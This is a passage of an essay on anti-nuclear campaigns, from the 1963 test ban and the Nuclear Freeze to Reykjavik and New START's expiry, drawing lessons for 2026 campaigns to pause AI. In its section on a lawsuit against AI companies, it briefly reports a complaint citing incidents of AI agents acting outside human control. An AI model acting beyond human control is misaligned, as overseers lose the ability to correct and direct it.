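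Public pressure is probably the best explanation for why Washington kept looking for an agreement after 1958. It explains the timing of the treaty less well, because by 1963 the American offer of a limited ban was four years old, and it was Khrushchev who changed his position. The treaty did not require either side's military to give up developing new weapons. China and France refused to sign because they still wanted to test in the atmosphere, and China's last atmospheric test was in 1980.

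### What the treaty left alone

The treaty ended most of the fallout. Strontium-90 in baby teeth fell sharply after the large atmospheric tests stopped, according to *Strontium-90 in baby teeth as a basis for estimating U.S. cancer deaths* (Mangano, Gaus and colleagues, 2023). The campaigners had protected children from a real hazard, though its size is uncertain.

The arms race continued. In April 1970 the Atomic Energy Commission told Stone that the United States had announced 98 tests before the treaty and 210 since. The first number was far too low. Lists that the two governments published in the 1990s give more complete totals:

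| | Up to the end of 1962 | From 1963 on |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 300 tests (about 17 a year) | 730 tests to 1992 (about 24 a year) |
| Soviet Union | 221 tests (about 16 a year) | 494 tests to 1990 (about 18 a year) |

The United States and the Soviet Union both averaged more tests a year after the treaty than before it, although neither again tested as often as it had in 1962. American laboratories used underground tests to develop smaller warheads, including those for MIRVs. When McNamara asked the Senate to approve the treaty, he also described plans to increase the American missile force from about 500 to more than 1,700 by 1966.

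Stone wrote that public support "evaporated rapidly" once atmospheric testing stopped. People who had worried that a child might get cancer were harder to move with warnings of a war that would kill everyone. He also thought that the peace movement had been too pleased with the treaty to examine what Kennedy had promised the Joint Chiefs. The St. Louis committee renamed itself the Committee for Environmental Information and turned to other kinds of pollution.

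### Kazakhstan and the 1996 test ban

Mass protest returned when underground tests also became a local health hazard. In February 1989 radioactive gas leaked from tests at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan. The poet Olzhas Suleimenov called for the site to close and founded a movement named Nevada-Semipalatinsk, in solidarity with protesters at the American site. The Soviet government cancelled most of the tests it had planned at Semipalatinsk that year. Kazakhstan's leader, Nursultan Nazarbayev, closed the site on 29 August 1991, after 456 tests. The movement clearly influenced events, though by then Moscow was also losing control of its republics.

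The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits underground tests as well. By August 2026, 179 states had ratified it (Gungor, 2026, *UN chief says nuclear tests 'shatter trust,' wants global test ban*). It cannot enter into force until 44 named countries ratify it, and nine of them have not, including the United States, China and Russia. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even so, there have been fewer than a dozen nuclear tests since 1996, six of them by North Korea, which last tested in 2017.

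That restraint is now in doubt. In late 2025 President Trump accused Russia and China of testing secretly, which both deny, and said he had told the Pentagon to start testing "on an equal basis". Russia replied that it would test only if the United States did so first, according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that UN officials were still warning both countries against testing on 31 August 2026. Verification is a weaker objection to a test ban than it was in 1963, because the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's monitoring network can detect fairly small explosions anywhere in the world.

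### Present harms in campaigns about AI

Campaigners who fear a catastrophe from AI have to decide how much to talk about harms that people can already see, such as chatbots that endanger children or software that replaces workers. The fallout campaign suggests that such harms can bring in many people who would ignore a forecast of extinction. But officials may then remove the visible harm while changing as little else as possible, as they did in 1963 by moving the tests underground.

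An AI company can often protect children without slowing its research. It can check users' ages and filter what its chatbots tell minors while it trains a more capable model. In 2025, California addressed child safety and catastrophic risk in separate laws. One requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who mention suicide and to remind minors to take breaks. The other requires developers of the largest models to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Campaigners who won only the chatbot law would have helped children without reducing the larger danger of a catastrophe.

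Job losses are more closely connected to catastrophic risk, because an AI system able to do most people's work would also have many of the abilities that safety advocates fear. A limit on AI capabilities could therefore address both concerns. But a government could instead respond to job losses with retraining or payments to displaced workers, and AI companies could carry on as before.

A modest measure can still make a stronger one easier to pass. The 1963 treaty improved relations between Washington and Moscow, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed five years later. However, the 1963 treaty created no inspectorate. A child-safety law could do more if it gave a regulator the staff and legal power to examine AI models, which a later law on catastrophic risk could also use. Campaigners would also have to watch for concessions to the industry. If a national child-safety law barred states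 from regulating the most capable models, it could leave catastrophic risk less regulated than before.

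## The nuclear freeze campaign and Reagan's turn to arms control

The 1963 test ban ended most fallout but left governments free to build new weapons. In 1980 American campaigners began calling on both superpowers to halt the entire nuclear arms race, a demand that would be harder to get around. The Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign won ballot measures across the country and a vote in the House of Representatives, but neither government adopted a freeze. But in 1987 Ronald Reagan, a longtime critic of arms control, signed the INF Treaty. Historians disagree about how much the movement influenced his decision. In the autumn of 2026, American campaigners against AI adopted the movement's slogan and a generous account of its achievements.

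### Forsberg's call

Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst and doctoral student at MIT, published her dry, four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" in 1980. She counted about 50,000 nuclear weapons in the American and Soviet arsenals and expected the two governments to build over 20,000 more in the next decade. She proposed that both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft designed to deliver them.

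Peace groups in the 1970s had often campaigned against one weapon at a time, such as the B-1 bomber. Forsberg thought most people avoided these campaigns because they involved technical arguments and asked the United States to act alone. Another problem was that if Congress cancelled one missile, the air force could ask for another, much as the weapons laboratories moved their tests underground after 1963. A freeze on every new weapon would prevent such substitutions.

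The demand was also mutual, so people who distrusted the Soviet Union could support it. Each side would keep the weapons it had, which Forsberg explained would preserve the rough balance between them. She predicted that the proposal "would attract overwhelming popular support".

A total ban is in one way easier to check than a limit. If a treaty allows each side 100 new missiles a year, the other side has to count them all and may miss a few extra, whereas under a ban a photograph of a single new missile proves a violation. Satellites could photograph test ranges and missile silos but not the inside of a warhead factory, and opponents of the freeze emphasized this limitation.

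Reagan's officials unintentionally helped the campaign recruit. According to The Nation, one defence official said the country could recover from an all-out nuclear war in "two to four years", and that everybody would survive "if there are enough shovels to go around", meaning shovels for digging shelters. In 1982 the journalist Jonathan Schell published *The Fate of the Earth*, which seriously explored whether a nuclear war could cause human extinction.

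### From local ballots to the 1984 election

Randy Kehler, who had resisted the Vietnam draft, and other activists put a freeze question on the ballot in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts in November 1980. It won 59% of the vote in districts that Reagan carried. In March 1982 about 160 Vermont town meetings endorsed the idea. That autumn, ten states and dozens of cities and counties voted on similar questions, and the freeze lost in only one state, Arizona. These ballots covered about a third of the American electorate. They had no legal force, but they gave volunteers a local campaign they could win and showed politicians how many of their voters agreed.

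On 12 June 1982, during a United Nations session on disarmament, an estimated one million people marched to Central Park in New York. It was the largest protest in American history up to then, although estimates of crowds that large are rough. Many of the marchers wanted far more than a freeze.

Religious groups gave the movement both members and respectability that peace organizations lacked. The Nation draws on *Freeze!*, a book by the historian Henry Maar, who considers religious groups the movement's most significant backers and calls the Catholic bishops its "moral backbone". In May 1983 the bishops voted 238 to 9 for a pastoral letter that supported agreements to halt the testing, production and deployment of new nuclear weapons. Retired admirals, labour unions and people worried about the federal budget also backed the campaign.

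Polls regularly found that 70% or more of Americans supported a mutual freeze. But support fell sharply when pollsters suggested that the Soviet Union might cheat or keep an advantage. Many supporters also didn't think a freeze was urgent, at least until late 1983. That December, 24% of people in a Gallup poll named nuclear war as the country's most important problem, nearly four times the share in July.

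*The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri, probably contributed to that increase. ABC broadcast it on 20 November 1983 to an audience of about 100 million. The filmmakers meant it to be apolitical, but a Freeze activist ran much of the publicity without ABC's knowledge. Other events made nuclear war seem closer that autumn. Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in September, and American missiles began arriving in Europe in the same week as the broadcast. Surveys of viewers found that the film changed few opinions about arms policy, so its main effect may have been to make people think about nuclear war.

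#### Support in Congress

In March 1982 Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, introduced a freeze resolution in the Senate. That August the House voted 204 to 202 to back Reagan's approach of seeking reductions first instead of a freeze. After Democrats gained seats in the midterm elections, the House passed a freeze resolution in May 1983 by 278 to 149, with an amendment under which the freeze would lapse if reductions did not follow. The Senate rejected a freeze by 58 to 40 that October.

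The House resolution was not binding, and members risked little by supporting it. Less than three weeks later, the House voted 239 to 186 to release money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. At least 92 of the 278 members who had voted for the freeze did not vote against the MX.

#### The cost of Democratic endorsement

The major Democratic candidates for president in 1984 endorsed a freeze, including the nominee, Walter Mondale. Reagan won 49 states. The election was a poor test of opinion on the Freeze, since the economy was growing quickly and Reagan was by then presenting himself as a candidate of peace, but the result looked like a public verdict on it. An idea that had won in Republican districts in 1980 was now identified with the Democrats, who had just lost badly. According to Maar, Kehler regretted aligning the campaign with politicians who had endorsed the freeze only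 because they disliked Reagan.

### How Reagan changed

In April 1982, with the campaign growing quickly, Reagan said in a radio address that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." He told people who protested against nuclear war, "I'm with you." He made that first statement to a domestic audience, in response to a protest movement, three years before his joint statement with Gorbachev.

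Reagan's language softened unevenly. Months after the radio address, he began claiming that Soviet agents were manipulating the movement, though the FBI and CIA found no evidence. In March 1983 he called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in a speech that urged evangelical Christians to oppose the freeze. His tone changed lastingly in January 1984, ten months before the election, when he gave a speech about the interests that Americans and Russians shared.

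Private records show that the White House took the campaign seriously. Reagan's communications director recalled that many officials saw the freeze as "a dagger pointed at the heart" of the administration's defence policies. William Clark, the national security adviser who wanted to keep the activists' influence secret, wrote that the movement might be the administration's most important national security "opportunity and challenge". These statements are good evidence that officials were worried, but they could have responded with better publicity without changing the weapons programme.

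After watching *The Day After* in October 1983, before it aired, Reagan wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". He also resolved to "have a deterrent" and to make sure there was never a nuclear war. Within days he told his secretary of state, George Shultz, that if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should visit the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. The word "issue" suggests that he was thinking partly about public opinion. But Reagan had long disliked relying on the threat of retaliation, and he saw no conflict between that dislike and building more missiles.

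#### The zero option and the INF Treaty

The administration's most important early proposal on missiles came before the Freeze was a national force, and the pressure for it came mainly from Europe. NATO was preparing to put 572 American missiles in Western Europe to counter the Soviet SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads. In November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the plan if the Soviet Union scrapped its SS-20s and similar older missiles, an offer that became known as the zero option. West German Social Democrats had already discussed a "zero solution", and about 250,000 people had protested in Bonn a month before Reagan's offer.

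Many experts thought the administration had designed the zero option to be rejected, and the Soviet Union did reject it. NATO went ahead with its deployment in November 1983, a month after an estimated two million people or more marched against it across Western Europe. The Soviet negotiators then walked out of the talks.

Talks resumed in March 1985, the month Gorbachev came to power. In February 1987 he stopped making limits on SDI a condition of an agreement on intermediate-range missiles, and that December he and Reagan signed the INF Treaty. It eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and allowed each country to send inspectors to the other's bases. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

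START I and later reductions followed, and the two countries' arsenals eventually shrank by more than 80%, according to The Nation. A freeze would have left in place all 50,000 weapons that Forsberg cited, so the later agreements went much further than the movement had asked for.

### The case that the movement mattered

Lawrence Wittner bases his case for the Freeze's influence on interviews as well as the order of events. Robert McFarlane, who succeeded Clark as national security adviser and had little reason to flatter the campaigners, told him that the administration had seen the Freeze as a threat to congressional support for new weapons and possibly to Reagan's re-election. Wittner also notes that Gorbachev said his thinking had absorbed ideas from antiwar organizations and movements of scientists and doctors. If so, the international movement may have influenced both leaders.

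The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf makes a narrower claim in his 1998 book on protest and arms control. He studies why governments seek agreements, not why the negotiations succeed or fail. He argues that protesters can make a refusal to negotiate unpopular, give members of Congress a reason to bargain with the president, and supply ideas that sympathetic officials use in internal disputes. Reagan had been in no hurry to begin talks on long-range weapons. In May 1982, with the Freeze growing and the Central Park march a month away, he proposed the negotiations that began in June and eventually led to START I.

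Members of Congress also used the MX to bargain. Several influential Democrats voted for the missile in 1983 in return for promises that Reagan would be more flexible in arms control talks. In 1985 Congress limited deployment to 50 missiles, half what the administration wanted. Cost and the lack of a safe place to put the missiles also weighed against the MX, but the public's interest in arms control made it easier for legislators to demand concessions.

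David Meyer gives a more mixed account of the Freeze. He argues that politicians and established arms control groups adopted its language, softened its demand and returned the country to a more familiar kind of arms control. This was an achievement for the campaigners, but it also contributed to their decline, since many supporters lost interest once Reagan was negotiating. Maar judges the movement more favorably. He credits Reagan and Gorbachev with standing up to hardliners, but concludes that public demand and antinuclear activism made the peace of the late 1980s possible.

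### The case against

The buildup and the missile deployments continued even when the movement was strongest. Reagan built the B-1 bomber, new submarine-launched missiles and some MXs, and NATO put its missiles in Europe on schedule, so some on the left complained that the Freeze had won nothing. Its leaders had chosen a moderate demand to attract the middle of the country, and ended up with a resolution that canceled no missiles. The complaint was right about 1983 but looks weaker after 1987, though by then the campaign had shrunk and was merging with SANE, the older group from the fallout protests.

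Gorbachev explains the timing of the INF Treaty better than the Freeze does. Reagan was under heavy public pressure to negotiate while Andropov and his successor, Konstantin Chernenko, were in power, but neither reached an agreement with him. Gorbachev accepted intrusive inspections and gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States did. The Nation argues that Reagan's turn to arms control had given Gorbachev the political room at home to make these concessions. It may have helped, but Gorbachev also wanted to reduce military spending and make the Soviet Union less isolated.

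Many conservatives believe that American strength brought the Soviet Union to terms. Their argument is strongest on the European missiles. If the United States and the Soviet Union had frozen deployment in mid-1982, the Soviets would have kept about 300 SS-20s with 900 warheads, and NATO would have had no comparable new missiles to trade for them. But the Soviets walked out of arms talks in 1983 over NATO's deployment, and they agreed to eliminate the missiles only after a change of leaders. The deployment gave Reagan something to trade, but it did not ensure that the Soviets would accept.

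The movement's best claim is that it helped bring the Reagan administration into negotiations with proposals that were later hard to withdraw. The clearest example is the zero option, which Reagan proposed publicly in 1981. When Gorbachev accepted its essentials in 1987, Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger objected that the deal would weaken the defence of Europe, but Reagan could hardly refuse his own offer. European protesters deserve more credit for this than the American Freeze does.

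### Krauthammer's objection

Charles Krauthammer's remark about "strategic vacuity" concerned the merits of the freeze, not its political effect. He defended deterrence against the peace movement throughout the early 1980s. He and other critics argued that a freeze would preserve the most dangerous features of the arsenals and prevent governments from correcting them.

Soviet land-based missiles were the usual example. The Soviet Union had 308 large SS-18 missiles, most of which could carry ten warheads each, or about 3,000 in total. The United States had just over 1,000 land-based missiles. Aiming two warheads at each American silo would take about 2,100, so the SS-18s alone could in theory threaten them all. A freeze would have left this threat in place while forbidding the United States to replace its silo missiles with mobile ones that were harder to hit. Depending on how negotiators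 wrote the rules, it could also have stopped both countries from replacing ageing submarines and bombers with quieter or safer models.

Supporters of the freeze replied that the threat to the silos mattered little, because American submarines and bombers would survive to retaliate. A commission appointed by Reagan agreed in 1983 that the different American forces would be hard to destroy all at once, although it still recommended the MX. Supporters could also point out that new weapons were as likely to threaten the other side's missiles as to survive an attack. The MX threatened Soviet missiles, and Reagan decided to put it in existing silos, where it was vulnerable.

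Krauthammer's objection would have been serious if the United States had been about to sign a freeze. In practice, the campaign put pressure on a government that could choose another policy. An unsound demand can still push officials towards a sound agreement, but campaigners who rely on this have little control over what officials choose.

### Was Star Wars partly an answer to the Freeze?

Reagan announced SDI in a televised speech six weeks before the House passed its freeze resolution. In the speech, he said that a freeze would make the country less secure and offered missile defence as another way to escape the threat of nuclear war.

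Some of the people involved in SDI had the movement in mind. McFarlane wanted a programme that would get around both the Freeze and the deadlock over the MX. Admiral James Watkins, the head of the navy and a Catholic, was troubled by the moral questions his bishops were raising, and he spoke in favour of missile defence when the Joint Chiefs met Reagan in February 1983. In her history of SDI, the journalist Frances FitzGerald strongly emphasises the role of domestic politics and the Freeze.

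But Reagan's interest in missile defence predated the Freeze. In 1979 he visited the underground headquarters that would track a Soviet attack and was dismayed to learn that it could do nothing to stop a missile. An adviser proposed missile defence as a campaign theme soon afterwards. The Freeze therefore probably affected when and how Reagan announced SDI more than whether he wanted it.

Campaigners who force a president to respond can't necessarily control the response. If the freeze campaign did hasten SDI, that influence counts against it as well as for it, because SDI later obstructed larger arms reductions, including at the Reykjavik summit of 1986.

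### Putting numbers on the movement's effect

In 2023, a researcher on a summer project compared protests against nuclear weapons, nuclear power, fossil fuels and several other technologies, and estimated how much they had changed the outcome. The researcher estimated that the Freeze protests raised the probability of Reagan's shift to arms control by 20–40 percentage points, and the probability of the international treaties that followed by 5–15 points. For example, if Reagan had a 70% chance of turning to arms control with the protests, he would have had a 30–50% chance without them.

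If the protests affected the treaties only by changing Reagan, the midpoints of the two estimates, 30 and 10 percentage points, imply that his shift raised the chance of the treaties by about 33 points, because 30% of 33 is about 10. Gorbachev could therefore also have had a large effect on that chance.

These figures are one person's judgment, made without a statistical model after only a few hours of research on each case. The researcher acknowledged having joined several AI protests and being unsure about the history. The comparison concentrated on cases in which protest might have worked, so it cannot be used to estimate how often protests fail. The figures are useful mainly because they include separate estimates for influence on a president and influence on a treaty, and the second is much lower.

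### The AI freeze campaigns of 2026

Irreplaceable, the group behind the October walkout, launched in August 2026. According to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026), its founders include climate activists, leaders of civil rights organizations and national labour unions, and it wants to "give voice to anxiety and anger about AI" and win federal legislation. It listed 18 partners for the walkout, including the Sunrise Movement, Public Citizen, the Women's March and National Nurses United. Few of these groups began as AI organizations, so the campaign could draw on their existing members, as the Freeze did through the churches.

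According to WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout calling for a pause*, the walkout's organizers wanted to pause the development of new AI until ordinary people have a greater voice in its use, a share of the economic gains and stronger safety protections. Forsberg's demand was narrower and applied equally to the Soviet Union. The three AI conditions concern the American public, and none involves China. They also don't specify who would decide whether the public had enough say or a large enough share of the benefits, so it is unclear when the pause would end.

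On 20 October people gathered in about 50 American cities and college campuses. About two dozen came to OpenAI's office in San Francisco, KQED reported. News reports gave no national total. At 24 people per site, the total would have been 1,200, and even ten times that would be only about 1% of the Central Park crowd. The comparison is a little unfair, because the 1982 march took place on a Saturday, more than two years after Forsberg's call, while Irreplaceable was two months old. The western Massachusetts ballots of 1980 would be a better comparison, although a walkout cannot show majority support among voters as those ballots did.

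Local organizers often had more immediate concerns than the pace of AI research. Students at Florida A&M University talked about surveillance. Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins* reports that speakers in Colorado raised cheating and jobs for new programmers, and that the organizer of the Denver rally called for a statewide moratorium and limits on data centres. At the Massachusetts State House, the head of a teachers' union demanded "educators, not ed-tech", according to Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026). This range of concerns gives the campaign many possible recruits, but a state limit on data centres might move construction elsewhere.

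#### The lawsuit

In November, Irreplaceable's education fund, Public Citizen and two other groups sued in San Francisco Superior Court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI from developing and releasing new models, according to Common Dreams. They argue that the companies are causing a public nuisance, which in law means an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public. In the complaint, they cite incidents in which AI agents acted outside human control and quote the companies' own executives and employees on the danger.

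The Freeze had nothing quite like this evidence, because missile manufacturers did not warn that their products might kill everyone. A court could also act without waiting for Congress. But the court would have to apply nuisance law very broadly to products that millions of people use, and an order against five American companies would not restrain a Chinese company.

The executives' warnings may also make a freeze harder to win. Irreplaceable quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic saying that "we must slow the pace" of improvement in AI models. But he wants outside evaluators and coordination among companies, measures that would still allow new models. Reagan similarly told protesters he was with them, then offered negotiations instead of a freeze. Those negotiations produced more than the protesters had asked for, but only after five years and a change of leadership in Moscow.

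### Lovely and Rothman on the Freeze as a model

Garrison Lovely argued for copying the Freeze in The Nation in September 2026, in an article adapted from his book *Obsolete*. He argues that a small group of experts dominates AI policy much as the "nuclear priesthood" once dominated arms policy, and that ordinary people don't need technical training to object to what AI companies are doing. He also thinks the Freeze changed what politicians thought possible, so people should not be quick to dismiss an international AI treaty as unrealistic. He concedes that the Freeze had advantages, including a danger that nobody could deny.

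On 30 November, Semafor reported on an anti-AI group's new campaign, modeled on the nuclear Freeze. Noah Rothman replied in National Review the next day, calling the people who want to freeze AI its "most dogmatic opponents" and using Krauthammer's verdict against them. He and Lovely are partly arguing about different things, since a campaign can be politically effective even if its central proposal is bad policy.

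Krauthammer's objection applies to AI in one important way. A freeze on new missiles would also have blocked safer missiles, and a freeze on new AI models could block models that are easier to control. Campaigners could exempt safety research, but they would then need a rule for deciding which research qualifies, and their proposal would lose some of the simplicity that made Forsberg's popular.

Lovely's history supports a more limited lesson than some campaigners draw. US-Soviet relations grew worse for more than a year after the Central Park march. By the end of 1983 the missiles were in Europe, the Soviet negotiators had gone home, and a NATO exercise called Able Archer had alarmed some Soviet officials. But Irreplaceable says on its walkout page that a million people filled Central Park and that "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink".

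Lovely also stresses that the Freeze was mutual, a feature the AI campaign has so far left out. Opponents can therefore say that a freeze would hand China the lead, and the campaign's stated demand gives supporters no ready reply. Adding China to the demand would answer the objection in a debate or on a ballot, but persuading Beijing to agree would be much harder.

The campaign to pause AI is also becoming associated with one side of American politics. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. According to HotNews.ro's *Senatorul american Bernie Sanders va declara Inteligența Artificială drept urgență națională*, Sanders plans to reintroduce it in 2027, and the idea is gaining support among progressives, including Michigan's senator-elect, Abdul El-Sayed. Democratic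 support may be the quickest way to get a vote in Congress, as it was in 1983. But if the next Democratic nominee endorses a freeze and loses in 2028, the campaign could face the same problem as Kehler's did after Mondale lost.

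## Abolition or arms control: the dispute over goals

People could support the Freeze whether they wanted stable arsenals or none at all. Other campaigns usually had to choose between these goals. Arms controllers and abolitionists have often backed the same treaties, but they disagree about what a treaty is for and what is worth giving up to get one.

### The two cases

Arms controllers start with the current risk of war. If the chance of a nuclear war were 1% a year, and limits, inspections and better communication halved it, the chance of war over 50 years would fall from about 39% to 22%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate the reduction in risk that a campaigner gives up by holding out for abolition.

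Arms controllers also doubt that a world without nuclear weapons would be stable. Ten hidden warheads make little difference when each side has 1,550, but they would give their owner a monopoly if everyone else had disarmed. Thomas Schelling argued in 2009 that countries in a disarmed world would keep plans to rebuild their weapons quickly, so any crisis could become a race to finish first. Finally, they argue that demanding abolition limits access to policymakers. Officials rarely take advice from people who think their central policy is immoral, and a senator who might accept a lower limit on warheads may not want to be associated with a demand for abolition.

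Abolitionists reply that limits mostly postpone nuclear war. Even if the risk is only half a percent a year, the chance of a nuclear war passes 60% within two centuries. They also think a treaty allowing 1,550 warheads makes that number seem acceptable and lets governments present themselves as responsible owners. Melissa Parke, who heads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), rejected the idea that anyone can manage nuclear arsenals responsibly, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026).

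Their other main argument is that limits last only while the powers find them convenient. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it.

Many people partly agree with both views. Ploughshares, a foundation that supports work against nuclear weapons, welcomes any step that reduces the danger but wants campaigners to link each step to the goal of eliminating the weapons.

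### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) let the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 keep their weapons for the time being, while all other members had to renounce nuclear weapons. In return, those other members got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise in Article VI that every party would "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament, though the article sets no deadline.

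The states without nuclear weapons kept some leverage. Several had refused to accept a permanent treaty, so the negotiators gave it an initial life of 25 years. In 1995 the members met in New York to decide whether to extend it permanently or for further fixed periods. The nuclear powers wanted a permanent extension. Indonesia and some other non-aligned countries preferred fixed periods, which would have let them demand progress on disarmament at each renewal.

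Campaigners also disagreed. A coalition of American arms control groups worked to extend the treaty permanently, fearing that an expiry date would encourage countries to keep open the option of building nuclear weapons. Abolitionists at the conference founded a network called Abolition 2000, which wanted governments to agree by 2000 on a timetable for eliminating the weapons.

The members extended the treaty permanently, without a vote. In exchange, the nuclear powers promised to conclude a test ban by 1996, to negotiate an end to the production of bomb material and to keep reducing their arsenals. The conference also called for a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. Governments finished the test ban on time, but it has never entered into force, and the talks on bomb material produced no agreement. In 2015 the United States blocked the final document of a review conference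 over a proposed meeting on the Middle Eastern zone, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

Abolitionists have a good case that the non-nuclear states gave away their best bargaining tool, the threat to let the treaty lapse, for promises that nobody could enforce. But the threat was weaker than it looked, because if Indonesia had let the treaty lapse, its neighbours would have been free to build weapons, while the United States and Russia would have kept theirs. The treaty has also helped keep the number of nuclear-armed states at nine, far below what Kennedy feared.

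### Reykjavik, October 1986

Reagan and Gorbachev came closer to agreeing on abolition than any other American and Soviet leaders. When they met in Reykjavik, Iceland, on 11 and 12 October 1986, Gorbachev offered to halve long-range weapons and to remove American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles from Europe. He also wanted both countries to stay in the ABM Treaty for at least ten more years and to confine work on SDI to the laboratory.

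Advisers worked through the night and agreed on a ceiling of 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers for each side. The next day, the Americans proposed eliminating all ballistic missiles within ten years, and the Soviets proposed eliminating all long-range nuclear weapons. Reagan then said he would be happy to eliminate every nuclear weapon, and Gorbachev answered that they could do it.

The Reykjavik talks collapsed over SDI, the American missile defence programme. Missile defence matters more as arsenals shrink, because interceptors that can stop 100 warheads hardly affect an attack with 6,000 but could stop an attack with 100. Gorbachev feared that the United States would have a shield ready just as the Soviet Union gave up its last missiles. Reagan wanted the shield as insurance against cheating and offered to share it, but Gorbachev did not believe him. Gorbachev insisted that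 tests stay in the laboratory, and Reagan refused.

Much of what the advisers had negotiated ended up in treaties. After Gorbachev stopped insisting on limits to SDI, the INF Treaty eliminated the intermediate-range missiles everywhere, and START I adopted the ceilings of 6,000 and 1,600. The proposal for zero did not survive. It alarmed Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, who flew to Camp David that November. Reagan agreed there to a statement that gave priority to the smaller reductions and reaffirmed deterrence.

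Arms controllers can point out that only the limits became law, but their own earlier agreements had mostly capped arsenals near existing levels or let them grow. It took two leaders who disliked the weapons themselves to propose a 50% cut. Reykjavik supports the abolitionists' view that an ambitious goal is valuable, at least when a president holds it. It also supports Schelling's doubts about abolition, since the two leaders could not agree on how each side would protect itself if the other cheated.

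### The 2007 article and the Prague speech

George Shultz, who had been at Reykjavik as secretary of state, held a conference at Stanford on the summit's twentieth anniversary to reconsider its ideas. A few months later, in January 2007, he published *A World Free of Nuclear Weapons* in The Wall Street Journal with William Perry, Henry Kissinger and Sam Nunn. Perry had been Bill Clinton's secretary of defense. All four had spent their careers working with deterrence, and two of them were Republicans.

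They endorsed abolition as a goal and listed steps towards it, including smaller arsenals, longer warning times for leaders, ratification of the test ban and better protection for bomb material. Most of the steps were standard arms control. The four men argued that the goal and the steps needed each other: "Without the bold vision, the actions will not be perceived as fair or urgent." Harold Brown and John Deutch, who had also held senior Pentagon posts, replied that November in *The Nuclear Disarmament Fantasy* that even aspiring to eliminate nuclear weapons could get in the way of practical measures.

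In Prague on 5 April 2009, President Obama committed the United States to seeking a world without nuclear weapons. He added that this might not happen in his lifetime and that the country would keep an effective arsenal until it did. He won the Nobel Peace Prize that year.

The practical results were mixed. Obama signed New START and held a series of summits at which governments agreed to secure or remove bomb material. He never brought the test ban to a Senate vote, and talks on a treaty to end the production of bomb material remained blocked. The four elder statesmen had made it politically safe for a president to talk about abolition, but arms controllers had already wanted the measures that succeeded. Brown and Deutch's fear looks exaggerated, since the goal of abolition did not prevent New START.

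### New START and the promise to modernize

Obama needed two-thirds of the Senate to ratify New START. Jon Kyl, the lead Republican negotiator, wanted guarantees that the government would renew its nuclear weapons and the factories and laboratories that supported them. The administration promised about $85 billion over ten years for the laboratories and factories and committed to new or updated missiles, submarines and bombers. The Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26 in December 2010.

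New START's warhead limit was about 30% below that of a 2002 treaty and 74% below START I's, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The actual reduction was smaller, because New START counted each bomber as one warhead however many weapons it could carry. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that the United States has up to 800 nuclear weapons available for its bombers.

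The United States continued to modernize its nuclear forces after New START expired. In 2025 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that operating and modernizing those forces would cost $946 billion over the decade to 2034. *After New START America weighs a new nuclear strategy* reports that the day after the treaty expired, the State Department's Thomas DiNanno promised to finish the programmes "that were initiated while New START entered into force".

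Abolitionists see this as proof that arms control achieves small cuts in exchange for large arsenals. That is a fair description of what happened, but the treaty probably caused less of the spending than the sequence suggests. The submarines and missiles were ageing, and Congress would have paid to replace many of them anyway. Without the treaty, the United States would also have gone without the more than 300 inspections that the two countries carried out under it. But the promise made it harder for later Democrats to cut the programmes, because their own party had agreed to them.

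### What followed New START's expiry

The treaty had been failing for years. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). In 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation over American support for Ukraine, and data exchanges ended too. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the State Department still found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits, though Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead cap in 2024.

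After New START expired on 5 February 2026, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said Russia would respect the old limits as long as the United States did. The Kremlin said both sides saw a need to start talks soon. DiNanno said the United States could expand its forces if the president ordered it. Within a week, Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported that the US Navy had begun putting more missiles on some submarines.

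Six months later there was still no dialogue, and Moscow saw no point in making new proposals, according to Коммерсантъ's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). When Trump met Xi and Putin in November, he said of nuclear weapons, "It's not an easy thing to do – give them up."

Both countries could grow their deployed forces without building a single new warhead, because they hold thousands in storage. The Federation of American Scientists estimates how many they could add:

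| | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | up to 400, over several years | about 400 |
| Submarine missiles | about 400–500, over many months | 200–300 |
| Bombers | up to 800 available, within days or weeks | hundreds |

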